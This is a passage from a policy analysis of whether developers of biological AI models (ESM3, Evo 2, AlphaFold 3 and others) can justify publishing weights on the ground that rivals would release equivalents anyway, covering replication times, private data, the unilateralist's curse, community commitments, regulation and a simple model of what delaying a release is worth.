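An open model of the same size does exist. Tsinghua University's *ProteinGLM* provides the weights of a protein language model with 100 billion parameters, compressed to use less memory. But the model works only with sequences, while ESM3 also takes structure and function, and the university's separate versions for design have at most seven billion parameters. The American company Profluent has released ProGen3 models with up to three billion parameters but no larger ones, according to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026).

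The most important open release since then came from ESM3's own developers. Biohub acquired EvolutionaryScale, and in May 2026 it published ESMC, a protein language model with six billion weights, together with ESMFold2. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that ESMC matches or exceeds far larger models of the previous generation, based on a test of predicting which parts of a protein touch. That is a different task from designing a protein to a mixed specification. About two years after ESM3's announcement, no other group appears to have released a model that does what the full version does. If EvolutionaryScale had justified publishing all 98 billion weights in 2024 by saying that a rival would soon release an equivalent model, that prediction would have been wrong.

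According to *A world model of protein biology*, Biohub's safety team compared its new models with existing open ones and tested whether the new ones added ability on specific tasks relevant to misuse, rather than relying on a forecast. Biohub then published the weights under the MIT licence.

### Laboratory hit rates for designed proteins

For protein design, developers prefer laboratory results to benchmark scores. The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of tested designs that bind to their intended target. Biohub used ESMFold2 to design proteins against five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of its minibinders (small, compact proteins) bound their targets, as did 15% to 29% of its antibody-based designs.

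It is much harder to say how far these open results trail the closed systems, because outsiders cannot run both on the same targets. Chai Discovery has kept its antibody design system, Chai-2, closed. According to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review written for NTI, Nabla and Isomorphic Labs do not give outsiders access to their latest models either.

Companies' published hit rates are not enough to compare a closed system with an open one. A hit rate depends on which targets the developers chose, how many designs they tested for each, and how tightly a protein had to bind to count as a hit. ESMFold2's hit rate ranged from 15% to 88% depending on the type of protein and the target, even though the model and team were the same. If a company reported 20% for a closed system on different targets, nobody could tell from the hit rates which system was better. Biohub's five targets are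 prominent in drug research, and at least one lies in a pathway that approved medicines already block, so the same model might do worse on an unfamiliar protein.

Open systems don't always follow closed ones either. In December 2025 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software. Teran reports that it runs about ten times faster than its predecessor and does work that previously required several specialised models. Scientists using an earlier version have designed proteins that bind about as tightly as antibody drugs. For designing ordinary binding proteins, a developer doesn't need to assume that someone else will release a comparable model, because capable open tools are already available.

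### Private data as a barrier

Isomorphic Labs' IsoDDE is the clearest example of a system that no outside group has matched. Teran reports that the company credits its large gains to proprietary data and methods. Ten months after the February 2026 announcement, no outside group had reported an equivalent, whereas the first copies of AlphaFold 3 took four months. The missing data and the missing description of the method may both be holding rivals back, and outsiders cannot tell how much each matters.

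Computing is the easier of a biological model's two main ingredients for a rival to obtain. A group with money can rent processors for a few months, and later groups usually find ways to use fewer. Hugging Face trained the middle-sized Carbon on 128 graphics processors, a small fraction of the number used for Evo 2. Much of the saving came from choosing the data, because most of a plant or animal genome is repetitive or has little known function. In an example from Hugging Face, only 5% of the raw DNA is informative, and a filter that keeps 80% of the informative part and removes 95% of the rest raises the informative share to about 46%. Carbon also reads DNA in blocks of six letters, which reduces the computation in the most demanding step by a factor of up to 36. Gengram's developers trained on 200 billion units of DNA, about a fiftieth of the amount used for the full Evo 2, and still report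 competitive results on several tests.

These savings are possible because DNA sequences are plentiful and public. Data on a molecule's structure or function are harder to get, because somebody has to make the molecule and study it in a laboratory. If each of the Protein Data Bank's roughly 200,000 structures cost $100,000 to determine, replacing the collection would cost $20 billion. Even at a tenth of that price, it would cost $2 billion, hundreds of times the cost of the largest training runs in biology. The teams that copied AlphaFold 3 paid none of this, but if one company had owned the structures, they would have had almost nothing to train on, even with the same processors.

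Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 159 use the Protein Data Bank, more than any other dataset. Epoch AI also suggests that computing power may matter even less for abilities related to misuse than for biological AI in general. Consistent with this, Teran found that models still struggle to predict the effects of mutations in viruses and to handle cases unlike their training data. A rival who trains a larger model on the same public sequences won't necessarily overcome these weaknesses.

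More developers now want data that others lack. Boltz, which grew out of the MIT team's open copy of AlphaFold 3, has signed agreements to train models on Pfizer's private data. Teran regards the OpenFold consortium's release of all its training data as an exception to the trend. If she is right, AlphaFold 3's short replication time will be a poor guide to how quickly the next generation of models will be replicated.

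The claim that someone else will release an equivalent model is hardest to defend when the model was trained on exclusive data. Publishing the weights also gives others some of what the model learned from those data, even if the data stay private.

### The foreign laboratory

For an American developer, the most plausible foreign rival is Chinese. In Epoch AI's database, Britain, Canada, Germany and Switzerland have far fewer models than the United States and China, and the remaining countries have only a handful each. The American share is larger among notable models than in the database as a whole.

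Chinese groups have repeatedly released capable models. Baidu and ByteDance both copied AlphaFold 3. Alibaba Cloud built GENERator, and its *Gener Project* promises to publish all the data, code and weights needed to replicate the work. In June, BGI (2026) announced an open model for the microbes that live in and on people. The strongest example is Tsinghua's protein model, because the university published the weights while an American company was withholding a model of about the same size. Teran adds that American export controls on advanced hardware have had limited effect on the pace of AI development abroad. An American developer can reasonably expect Chinese groups to keep publishing structure predictors and medium-sized sequence models.

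That expectation is weaker for any particular model. Chinese developers have their own purposes. Genos, for example, emphasizes human genomes and medicine and is not a copy of Evo 2. Foreign laboratories can also stop releasing open models for the same reasons as American ones. Teran reports that Alibaba may be moving from open to closed releases to make more money, though her remark concerns the company in general and GENERator may be unaffected. A forecast based on what Alibaba published in 2025 could be out of date by 2027.

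The division between domestic and foreign developers is also less sharp than the word "foreign" suggests. About 29% of the models whose makers Epoch AI could identify came from organisations in more than one country. This is probably an underestimate, because Epoch AI records only where each organisation has its headquarters. Hugging Face, for example, built Carbon with the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing and a genetics institute and university in Naples, and about 70% of the DNA in Carbon's main training stage follows Alibaba's GENERator recipe. A developer who publishes to keep up with a foreign laboratory may be releasing work that the laboratory will use, or building on work it has already released.

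### The lag in general-purpose AI

The gap between open and closed models is smaller for general-purpose language models. Turner's *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a newsletter on AI and biology, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The gap was eight points on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

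The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the test results to allow for chance, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, so a model could qualify while losing in most of them. Developers of closed models also keep their most capable models private for a time before releasing them.

Baidu and Chai Discovery took four months to copy AlphaFold 3, which matches Epoch AI's figure, but Epoch AI measures the time until any open model reaches a given overall score. Several wealthy companies compete to reach that score, using largely public text. Few groups are trying to build another full-size ESM3, and a high overall score wouldn't show that an open model had a particular biological ability.

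General-purpose language models could nevertheless make biological models faster to replicate. In November 2026 Hugging Face and its partners released Carbon-X, made by training Qwen3-14B, an open language model from Alibaba, on a mixture of DNA, biology papers and ordinary text. According to *Hugging Face 开源 Carbon‑X* (杨, 2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, Carbon-X averaged 66.7% on five DNA tests, 27 points more than Qwen3-14B and just behind the 67.5% of OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol. The closed model still did better on complicated insertions and deletions. Carbon-X's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data, as the Arc Institute had done for Evo 2. A group that starts from an open language model doesn't have to pay to train one from scratch, so teams that have never built a genome model may be able to produce a competing one.

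### Features that predict quick replication

| Model | Main training data | What the developer disclosed about the method | When an outside group matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Public structures | A detailed outline | 4 months for general accuracy, over 22 for antibodies |
| Evo 2, smaller version | Public DNA | Everything | At most 21 months, on most of one developer's tests |
| Evo 2, full version | Public DNA | Everything | No model of that size by October 2026 |
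| ESM3, full version | Natural sequences and predicted structures | A paper and a small open version | No full equivalent after about two years |
| IsoDDE | Partly private | Almost nothing | No match after ten months |

The table has too few cases to support a formula for predicting how quickly a model will be replicated, but public training data deserves the most weight, because without it a rival has to repeat years of laboratory work. A detailed description of the method comes second. The groups that copied AlphaFold 3 had both, while those trying to match IsoDDE have neither.

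The cost of training slows replication mainly for the most expensive models. Boltz-1 and Carbon needed computing power that a university or medium-sized company could obtain with some help. ESM3 and the full Evo 2 cost far more to train, and no one has fully matched either, even though their developers described how they work. Later groups may reach the same abilities with smaller models, as Hugging Face did for the smaller Evo 2, so this barrier tends to weaken over time.

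Demand for a replica depends on whether the developer restricts the original. Because AlphaFold 3 was restricted, groups that replicated it had ready customers. An open model creates little demand for a duplicate, and a closed model with few commercial uses may not create much either. A developer who withholds a model that many companies want will therefore probably face competitors sooner than the record of open models suggests.

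Copying is also faster when everyone agrees on how to measure success. Structure prediction has public contests and a right answer for each protein. Genome models have many tests but no agreed standard, and a design system's hit rate depends on how its developers ran the experiment. If nobody publicly measures the worrying ability, rivals have no score to aim for, and the developer cannot check whether a new model has that ability.

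## Whether one group's release changes what other groups do

The independence premise is that a rival will publish a similar model whether or not this developer does. This is rarely true of biological AI models, because research groups watch one another closely and build on one another's work. Releasing a model usually helps rivals develop their own, and withholding it can push them to try harder if they want it badly enough. Recorded replication times can't separate these effects, because each is measured from an announcement that the rivals had already seen.

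### How a release brings rivals forward

A successful model shows other groups that the problem is solvable, and sometimes that they need to change how they work. When the first AlphaFold won the CASP contest in 2018, Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote of a "broad sense of existential angst" among academics in the field. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, he believed universities needed larger teams, better software engineering and far more computing power to keep up. In 2021 he co-founded OpenFold, which is organised that way.

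Published weights save rivals more work than a proof of concept does. Epoch AI's database contains 1,196 models, 253 of them fine-tuned. Of those 253, 58 build on ESM-2, 15 on ProtBERT, and seven each on AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2. Most fine-tuned models do a narrow job, such as predicting a protein's function, and don't compete with the model they started from. If nobody had published ESM-2, many of those 58 would presumably have built on another model. The count therefore shows that groups use what others release, but not how many projects depended on a particular release.

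Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) report in *AI and biosecurity* that other scientists had fine-tuned the first Evo within weeks of its release.

Releasing code and data also saves other groups money. Meta used parts of OpenFold's software in its own structure predictor, ESMFold. OpenFold used about $17 million of donated computing to copy AlphaFold 3, and AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that the training dataset alone cost around $15 million to make. The consortium published that dataset in March 2026, so the next group to train such a model can avoid the largest expense.

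A released model also gives rivals something to beat. They can run it on their own tests, find its weaknesses and advertise a higher score, as Hugging Face did when it compared Carbon with the smaller Evo 2.

Finally, each release strengthens the expectation that others will publish, which makes the next refusal harder to defend. Bloomfield and colleagues describe publishing weights as the norm in academic research, and the protest over AlphaFold 3 showed that scientists defend that norm. In GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, AlQuraishi worried that the journal's exception in that case might lower standards of openness across the field. A refusal that people accept can therefore weaken the norm and make another refusal easier.

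### When withholding provokes a copy

AlphaFold 3 is the clearest case of a group withholding a model and prompting others to copy it. DeepMind's terms prohibited commercial use, fine-tuning the model, and training another model on its output. GEN reported in June 2024 that AlQuraishi's group had already begun a reproduction, partly so that others could train versions on private data. Drug companies helped pay for the reproduction because they did not want to depend on Google. Split among 37 contributors, $17 million is about $460,000 each, which Understanding AI describes as cheaper than licensing a commercial model.

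Some of the work on OpenFold would have happened without DeepMind's restrictions on AlphaFold 3. Drug companies had agreed to help fund OpenFold in June 2022, two years before AlphaFold 3 came out. The restrictions made the work more urgent and brought it more customers.

Secrecy about hazardous biological information may backfire. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish warn that trying to suppress something can draw attention to it, and that people frustrated by a strict discussion group may start a more permissive one. They support this mostly with anecdotes and invented examples. AI models are also only loosely comparable to information, because rebuilding a model takes far more skill and money than repeating a fact.

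Other groups' incentive to copy a withheld model depends on who is denied access to it. If DeepMind had let vetted drug companies use AlphaFold 3, fewer groups would probably have had a reason to build a copy.

A developer might reasonably argue that withholding its model would lead someone else to release an open copy sooner, but this contradicts the premise that other groups' releases don't depend on what the developer does. The argument also needs evidence that someone wants the model enough to rebuild it.

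### The unilateralist's curse

Even groups that ignore one another can produce a release that most of them think unwise. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value with some error. If the step is in fact harmful, the person with the most favourable estimate may still think it worthwhile and go ahead, and the others' caution does not prevent it. They call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can occur even if no one is selfish or generally biased towards action.

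If each of *N* groups has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to release, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose ten groups could each release a similar model, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so. If one group withholds its model, there is a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) that at least one of the other nine releases theirs, and a 39% chance that none does. If it releases, such a model is certain to become public. The group's choice looks much less important if withholding is instead compared with the 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of the ten releases, but that figure is calculated as if the group were only 10% likely to release.

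The result depends heavily on the number of rivals.

| Other groups able to release, each 10% likely to | Chance that at least one releases | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 81% |
| 9 | 61% | 39% |
| 30 | 96% | 4% |

The developer of a very large genome model is probably near the top of this table, and the developer of a small protein model near the bottom. The 39% also falls over time, to 15% by the end of the second year if each group has a 10% chance of releasing each year.

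Real groups do not decide independently, since they read the same papers and apply to the same funders. If each of the ten groups is still 10% likely to release but their decisions tend to coincide, the chance that at least one releases is below the 65% calculated for independent decisions. However, a group inclined to release has reason to think that others are too, so 61% may be too low an estimate of the chance that at least one of the other nine will release.

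Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should discount their own optimism. In one version of their model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead if they estimate the value to be above zero, but when four people are able to act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. They also propose simpler rules, such as a majority vote among those able to act. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse does not affect people who properly allow for it. In practice, a developer would have to know roughly how many others could release such a model and trust them to make the same adjustment.

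Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues from history that dissidents acting alone have often done much good. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their rule might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars were often too deferential, so some rashness helped to correct for that. Developers of biological models mostly publish by default, so they have little excess caution to correct.

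### Expectations that fulfil themselves

Under the argument for release, each developer acts on a forecast of what the others will do, which the ten-group calculation leaves out. This forecast can be self-fulfilling. Suppose each of the ten groups values the credit for releasing the model at 1 and counts the harm of its becoming public as a loss of 2. A group that releases gets 1 − 2 = −1. A group that withholds can expect −2 times the chance that another group releases. Withholding is therefore better when that chance is below 50%, and releasing is better when it is above 50%.

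At 61%, the group releases its model. If the other nine make the same calculation, they release too, so a release that each group forecast at 61% becomes certain. If the groups had the same models and values but each thought every other group only 5% likely to release, each would put the chance of at least one other release at 37%, and all ten would hold back.

Now suppose one rival values the credit at 3. It gains from releasing whatever the others do, so the independence premise is true of that rival. The groups that value the credit at 1 would all prefer that nobody release, and each would hold back if it were sure the others would too. An observer can't easily tell the two kinds of rival apart, because both publish when they expect others to. A long record of open releases therefore doesn't show that the groups would have published regardless of what others did.

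Bostrom and colleagues describe a case in which such a forecast led a scientist to abandon his restraint. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might set off an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues about his idea, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

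Distrust among protein designers makes mutual restraint harder. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)*, report a survey of the Rosetta Commons community. Roughly half of the respondents had come across at least one published article whose safety or security implications concerned them, and opinions varied widely on whether such concerns ever justify restricting a tool. But most did not believe developers' stated safety reasons for past restrictions. Some doubted, for example, that safety was DeepMind's only reason for withholding the weights of AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of mutations. The survey covers one community with a strong attachment to open software, so other developers may be more trusting. Still, a group that withholds a model for safety can't assume that its rivals will do the same, because they may suspect a commercial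 motive and start building a copy.

### The 2024 community commitments

Protein designers have tried to agree on common standards. In October 2023 the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held a summit on AI safety, and the discussions led to a public statement the following March. *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) contains ten voluntary commitments. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries backed it at the launch, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024). By April 2025 it had 186 signatories, including AlQuraishi, David Baker, Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, and scientists from EvolutionaryScale, Profluent and Google DeepMind.

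The signatories promise to evaluate their software for risks before release and to limit the release of any system with meaningful risks that they cannot resolve. They also promise to review the field's risks at regular, secure meetings and to report concerning research. They still start from openness and warn against using safety as an unjustified excuse to limit it.

These promises give a developer little assurance about its rivals. Each signatory decides for itself which risks are meaningful and how to carry out the commitments, so the most optimistic one can still release a model that the others would withhold. No signatory promises to withhold a model on condition that the others do the same. The meetings come closest to a remedy, since Bostrom and colleagues first recommend sharing evidence and reasoning before anyone acts.

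The signatories have visibly kept some of their promises. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) describes a January 2025 meeting of scientists and policymakers, followed the next day by a workshop to advance the commitments. The *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* report then recommended actions for scientists, policy staff and funders.

There is much less evidence that developers routinely evaluate their models before release. Epoch AI's database lists only about nine specialised biological models whose developers report testing them for dangerous abilities.

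These figures do not measure compliance, because the database includes groups that never signed and many models that are plainly harmless. But the signatories also agreed to communicate the risks of their research, for instance by disclosing them when they publish software. If they did this routinely, the total would probably be higher.

### Journals, funders and law

Journals can influence groups that have not signed any agreement, because almost every academic wants to publish. Bostrom and colleagues cite an early-2000s agreement among scientific journals to screen papers for information that is especially easy to misuse and to seek outside advice on those papers. For AI models, though, a journal's review often comes too late. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 about a year before *Nature* published the paper, so the editors could not have kept the weights private. Journals also usually require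 code, which pushes developers towards release.

Funders can step in before anyone trains a model. Rivera recommends that the White House science office adopt a narrow definition of computer-based pathogen research and require a review of such work both before the grant and before release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also says funders should make support conditional on a biosecurity review, but finds that they enforce such conditions unevenly and that risky work overlaps with medicine. Funders' rules also don't cover companies that pay for their own research.

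A law could cover both companies and universities, and developers would not have to trust one another. Bloomfield and colleagues call voluntary commitments "necessary but insufficient", and point out that society does not rely on scientists' promises alone to protect human research subjects or to keep Ebola virus contained. They want governments to require independent evaluation of a narrow class of biological models before release, and to have the power to restrict access if necessary. The class would include models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain. The first threshold is roughly 100 times the computing used for the largest ESM3 model, so for now nearly all the models covered would be in the second group.

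Existing rules fall well short of this. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report models above a computing threshold, but the government has since rescinded it. Rivera also considers such thresholds a poor guide to risk. The European Union requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report incidents, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that the EU partly exempts openly released models. In August 2026 the research organisation RAND was still recommending protection for biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

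### Groups outside any agreement

Sceptics can reply that none of these measures binds a group that refuses to take part. Only six of the 186 signatories to the 2024 statement give an address in China, and none is listed under Baidu or ByteDance, both of which copied AlphaFold 3. National laws don't bind groups in other countries, so Bostrom and colleagues observe that the country with the most favourable view of a technology can end up deciding for everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has joined, has no system for checking compliance and was not written with AI models in mind.

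However, most of this work involves only a few countries. When Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications describing biological models, 83% had an author in the United States, Britain, China or Germany. Of the 20 models that used the most computing, 18 had an American author. Those figures date from 2024, and Chinese groups have released much more since, but rules in a few countries would still reach most of the important developers. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to align their rules so that developers cannot escape them by moving, and think the leading countries should act even if others are slow to follow.

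An agreement can also help without binding every group. In the ten-group example, suppose six of the other nine groups reliably hold back. The chance that at least one of the remaining three releases is 27%, down from 61%. This assumes that the three are no more likely to release than the rest, but groups that refuse to sign may well be. If each of them is 50% likely to release, the chance that at least one does is 88%, and the agreement has achieved little. The sceptics' reply is therefore strong when the groups outside the agreement are both capable and determined. Even then, the signatories' restraint may slow those groups, which also build on the code, weights and data that others publish.

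AI agents may increase the number of groups that can copy a model. An agent is a general-purpose AI system that plans and carries out long tasks using other software. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI, warned that agents may increasingly be able to use public material to approximate some functions of restricted biological tools. That would weaken any safeguard that relies mainly on restricting access to a single tool. The Forum calls its concerns preliminary and recommends testing whether agents can approximate these functions.

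If the warning is right, a developer with nine plausible rivals today could have thirty in a few years, some with no ties to the scientific community and no reputation to protect. Agents would make the least difference for models that depend on private laboratory data, because they cannot get that data from published papers.

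## How to calculate what a delay is worth

If a rival will publish an equivalent model whatever this developer does, withholding the model only gains time. The delay premise is that this time is worth little. How much it is worth depends on how long the rival takes and how quickly defences improve, and a simple formula combines the two. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of the real risk from any model.

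### The formula

The calculation needs three quantities.

- *h* is the expected harm per year that public availability adds at first, averaged over everything that might happen.
- *d* is the rate at which that added harm fades as defences improve.
- *m* is the rate at which a rival release arrives. The average wait is 1/*m* years, so *m* = 2 means an average wait of six months.

If the developer releases the model today, the added harm starts at *h* a year and shrinks at a constant proportional rate *d*, so after *t* years it is *h*e^(−*dt*) a year. The total over all future years is *h*/*d*.

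If the developer withholds the model, the harm starts only when the rival publishes. The chance that the rival has still not published after *t* years is e^(−*mt*). Withholding can therefore be expected to avert harm at a rate of *h*e^(−*dt*) × e^(−*mt*), or *h*e^(−(*m* + *d*)*t*). Over all future years that adds up to:

harm averted = *h*/(*m* + *d*)

Dividing by *h*/*d*, the total harm from releasing today, gives:

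share of the harm averted = *d*/(*m* + *d*)

Suppose the added harm halves every two years, which makes *d* about 0.35. Releasing today then causes as much total harm as 2.9 years at the starting rate. If the rival takes six months on average, withholding averts 0.43 years' worth, or 15% of the total. If the rival takes two years on average, withholding averts 1.2 years' worth, or 41%.

| Average wait for the rival | Share averted if the added harm halves every year | Every two years | Every five years |
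|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% | 15% | 6% |
| 2 years | 58% | 41% | 22% |
| 5 years | 78% | 63% | 41% |

If the harm halves every two years, an average wait of four months, which is how long rivals took to copy AlphaFold 3, would avert about 10% of it. An average wait of 21 months, the longest the smaller Evo 2 can have gone unmatched, would avert 38%. Even averting 10% may be worthwhile if the total harm is large.

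In the limiting case where defences never improve, *d* is zero and releasing the model today adds harm *h* every year indefinitely. Withholding it delays the start of that harm until the rival publishes, so the developer prevents only the harm that would have occurred during the wait. On average that is *h*/*m*, or two years' worth of harm if the average wait is two years.

If defences never reduce the harm, the delay averts two years' worth of it. That is more than the 1.2 years' worth averted when the harm halves every two years, because the avoided harm doesn't fade during the wait. But the total harm is then endless, so the share averted is zero. A developer who looks only at the share could wrongly conclude that delay is worthless when defences are hopeless.

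### Whether anyone uses the wait

The formula assumes that defences improve at the same pace whether or not the model is public, and some do. For example, on 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*.

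Under that timetable, a few months can make a large difference. Suppose a developer withheld a model at the start of December 2026. If rivals took six months on average to publish an equivalent, there would be an 18% chance that none had done so by October 2027, when the policy would be fully in force. If they took two years on average, the chance would be 65%.

The policy will not remove the risk even then. It applies only to federally funded researchers, and in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI calls on Congress to cover the rest. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy does not cover machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that the agency enforcing it would get enough money. More measures may follow. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026)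 describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

Other defences may not improve until a model is public, because defenders lack access to it or see no urgency. In that case, defenders are no better prepared when the rival publishes than they would have been on the day of the developer's own release, so withholding delays the harm but averts none of it. *d* must therefore be the rate at which defences improve during the wait. If early access to the model helped defenders halve the added harm every year instead of every two, the share averted would rise from 15% to 26% for a six-month wait, and from 41% to 58% for a two-year wait.

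Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She expects any fixed level of AI ability to become cheap and widespread eventually, so she opposes trying to restrict it forever. But she considers a lag of months or years valuable, and suggests using it for measures such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, stockpiles of protective equipment and more monitoring for outbreaks. She also notes that good forecasts lengthen the buffer, because defenders who know what is coming can start before anyone has built the model.

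The defenders' speed matters more than the length of the delay. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) analyses general-purpose AI using the same assumption about how substitutes arrive. In one of his examples, defenders take two years on average to put a protection in place, and a sophisticated attacker takes three months to obtain a similar model. If the developer withholds its model for a year to give defenders a head start, they have an 11% chance of finishing before the attacker obtains a similar one. Withholding the model indefinitely would hardly raise that chance.

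Software developers can often fix a flaw during a short delay. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) works out how long a company should have to do this before others reveal the flaw. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) notes that programmers can often write a repair within weeks and send it to users automatically, whereas viruses such as HIV still have no vaccine. For biological models, a six-month delay may therefore be long enough to update screening software but far too short to develop a new drug.

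### The same calculation for benefits

A rival's release also supplies benefits. Let *b* be the yearly benefit of having the model public, and *g* the rate at which that benefit fades as better tools replace it. The developer's release then adds *b*/(*m* + *g*), by the same steps as before. If the benefits halve every two years and the rival takes six months on average, releasing today adds only 15% of the model's total benefits, because the rival's release would have provided the rest.

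A developer therefore can't use a nearby rival to dismiss the harms of release while counting the benefits in full. If harms and benefits fade at the same rate, the net gain from releasing is:

(*b* − *h*)/(*m* + *d*)

The rival's speed appears only in the denominator, so it changes how much the decision matters but not which choice is better. Suppose the benefits start at three units a year and the harms at two. Releasing is better by 0.43 units if the rival takes six months on average, and by 1.2 units if it takes two years. If the benefits start at two and the harms at three, withholding is better by the same amounts. News that a rival is close is therefore a reason to worry less about the decision, but it isn't a reason to release.

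The rival's speed can change whether releasing is better than withholding when harms and benefits fade at different rates. Suppose the benefits start 30% higher than the harms but halve every year, while the harms halve every two years. Releasing is slightly better if the rival takes six months on average, and withholding is better if it takes two years. The developer's choice mainly affects the next few months if the rival is close behind, and the benefits are still larger then. If the rival is slower, the choice also affects later years, when the benefits have faded and much of the harm remains.

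A rival that is close to releasing its own model can also weaken the case for release. For example, the benefits might start 20% lower than the harms but halve every two years, while the harms halve every year. Withholding is then better if the rival will release in six months, and releasing is better if it will take two years.

For biological models, benefits may well fade faster than harms. Scientists move to a better tool when one appears, as many did after AlphaFold 2. Harms may even grow for a time. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that information can become more hazardous if using it depends on a technique that is about to become much cheaper. A rival close to releasing a similar model can then be a reason to release, but only if the benefits over the next few months exceed the harms over the same period. The developer still has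 to compare the two, which the "someone else will release it" argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Commey's simulations also suggest that the benefits deserve as much attention as the rival. He compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and the size of the benefits affected which policy came out best at least as much as how quickly attackers found a substitute. The results depended heavily on the range of assumptions he allowed. Strictly controlled access was best in 8% of cases with a narrow range and 32% with a wide one.

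### Credit and priority

A rival's release provides most of the same benefits to the public, but the rival gets the credit for being first. Developers therefore have a reason to publish quickly that is unrelated to safety, and this reason doesn't weaken as the rival gets closer to releasing.

Suppose a model's harms exceed its benefits by one unit a year at first, and both halve every two years. The developer cares about the public as much as about itself, and values the credit for being first at half a unit. If the rival is two years away on average, releasing the model does the public 1.2 units of net harm, so the developer withholds it. If the rival is six months away on average, the net harm is only 0.43 units, so the developer releases the model for the credit. Release leaves the public worse off in both cases. The developer might sincerely say it released the model because the rival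 was close, but it would have withheld the model without the credit.

The best measurements of what scientists lose by coming second are from structural biology, the field that produced AlphaFold's training data. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the Protein Data Bank to find 1,611 races in which teams independently worked out the same or nearly the same structure. The second team's paper was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations, though that still left it with 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

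Scientists overestimate both the citations they would lose if another team published first and the chance of that happening. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average predicted a 59% loss of citations. They also put the chance of another team publishing first, after they had submitted their own paper, at 27%, compared with an observed 3%. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), teams in the most competitive races deposited their results two months sooner than teams working on less sought-after proteins, and did lower-quality work.

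Nobody has made the same measurements for AI models. A protein structure has one right answer, so a second paper on it may add less than a second model that is faster or easier to use. But if developers of biological models share these fears, they probably overestimate both how close their rivals are and how much they would lose by waiting. Overestimating how close rivals are matters more here, because it also makes the arrival premise look stronger than it is.

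Commey notes that a company selling access to a model may keep it closed for longer than is good for the public, while a company that wants its model to become the standard may release it too readily because other people would suffer the harm from misuse.

### Who the likely misusers are

So far *h* has covered all misusers together, but a delay affects some much more than others. Lewis and colleagues argue that widely sharing hazardous information that is easy to rediscover is relatively safe if the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, because they probably know it already or soon will, and well-meaning people benefit. Publishing it can be risky if the likely misusers are many and unskilled, even when an expert could easily work it out, because many of those misusers could never have done so themselves.

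Withholding a model averts a smaller share of the harm from sophisticated misusers because they can build a private copy, while unskilled misusers have to wait for the rival to publish. Suppose the rival takes two years on average, a sophisticated group working independently takes six months, and the harm the model adds halves every two years. Under the formula, withholding then averts 41% of the harm from unskilled misusers but only 12% of the harm from the sophisticated group.

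People who can't do laboratory work gain little from a protein design model, so the least skilled are not the main concern. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use a result but not to produce it. They add that published weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. For a biological model, a trained biologist with a laboratory but no large computing budget fits both descriptions.

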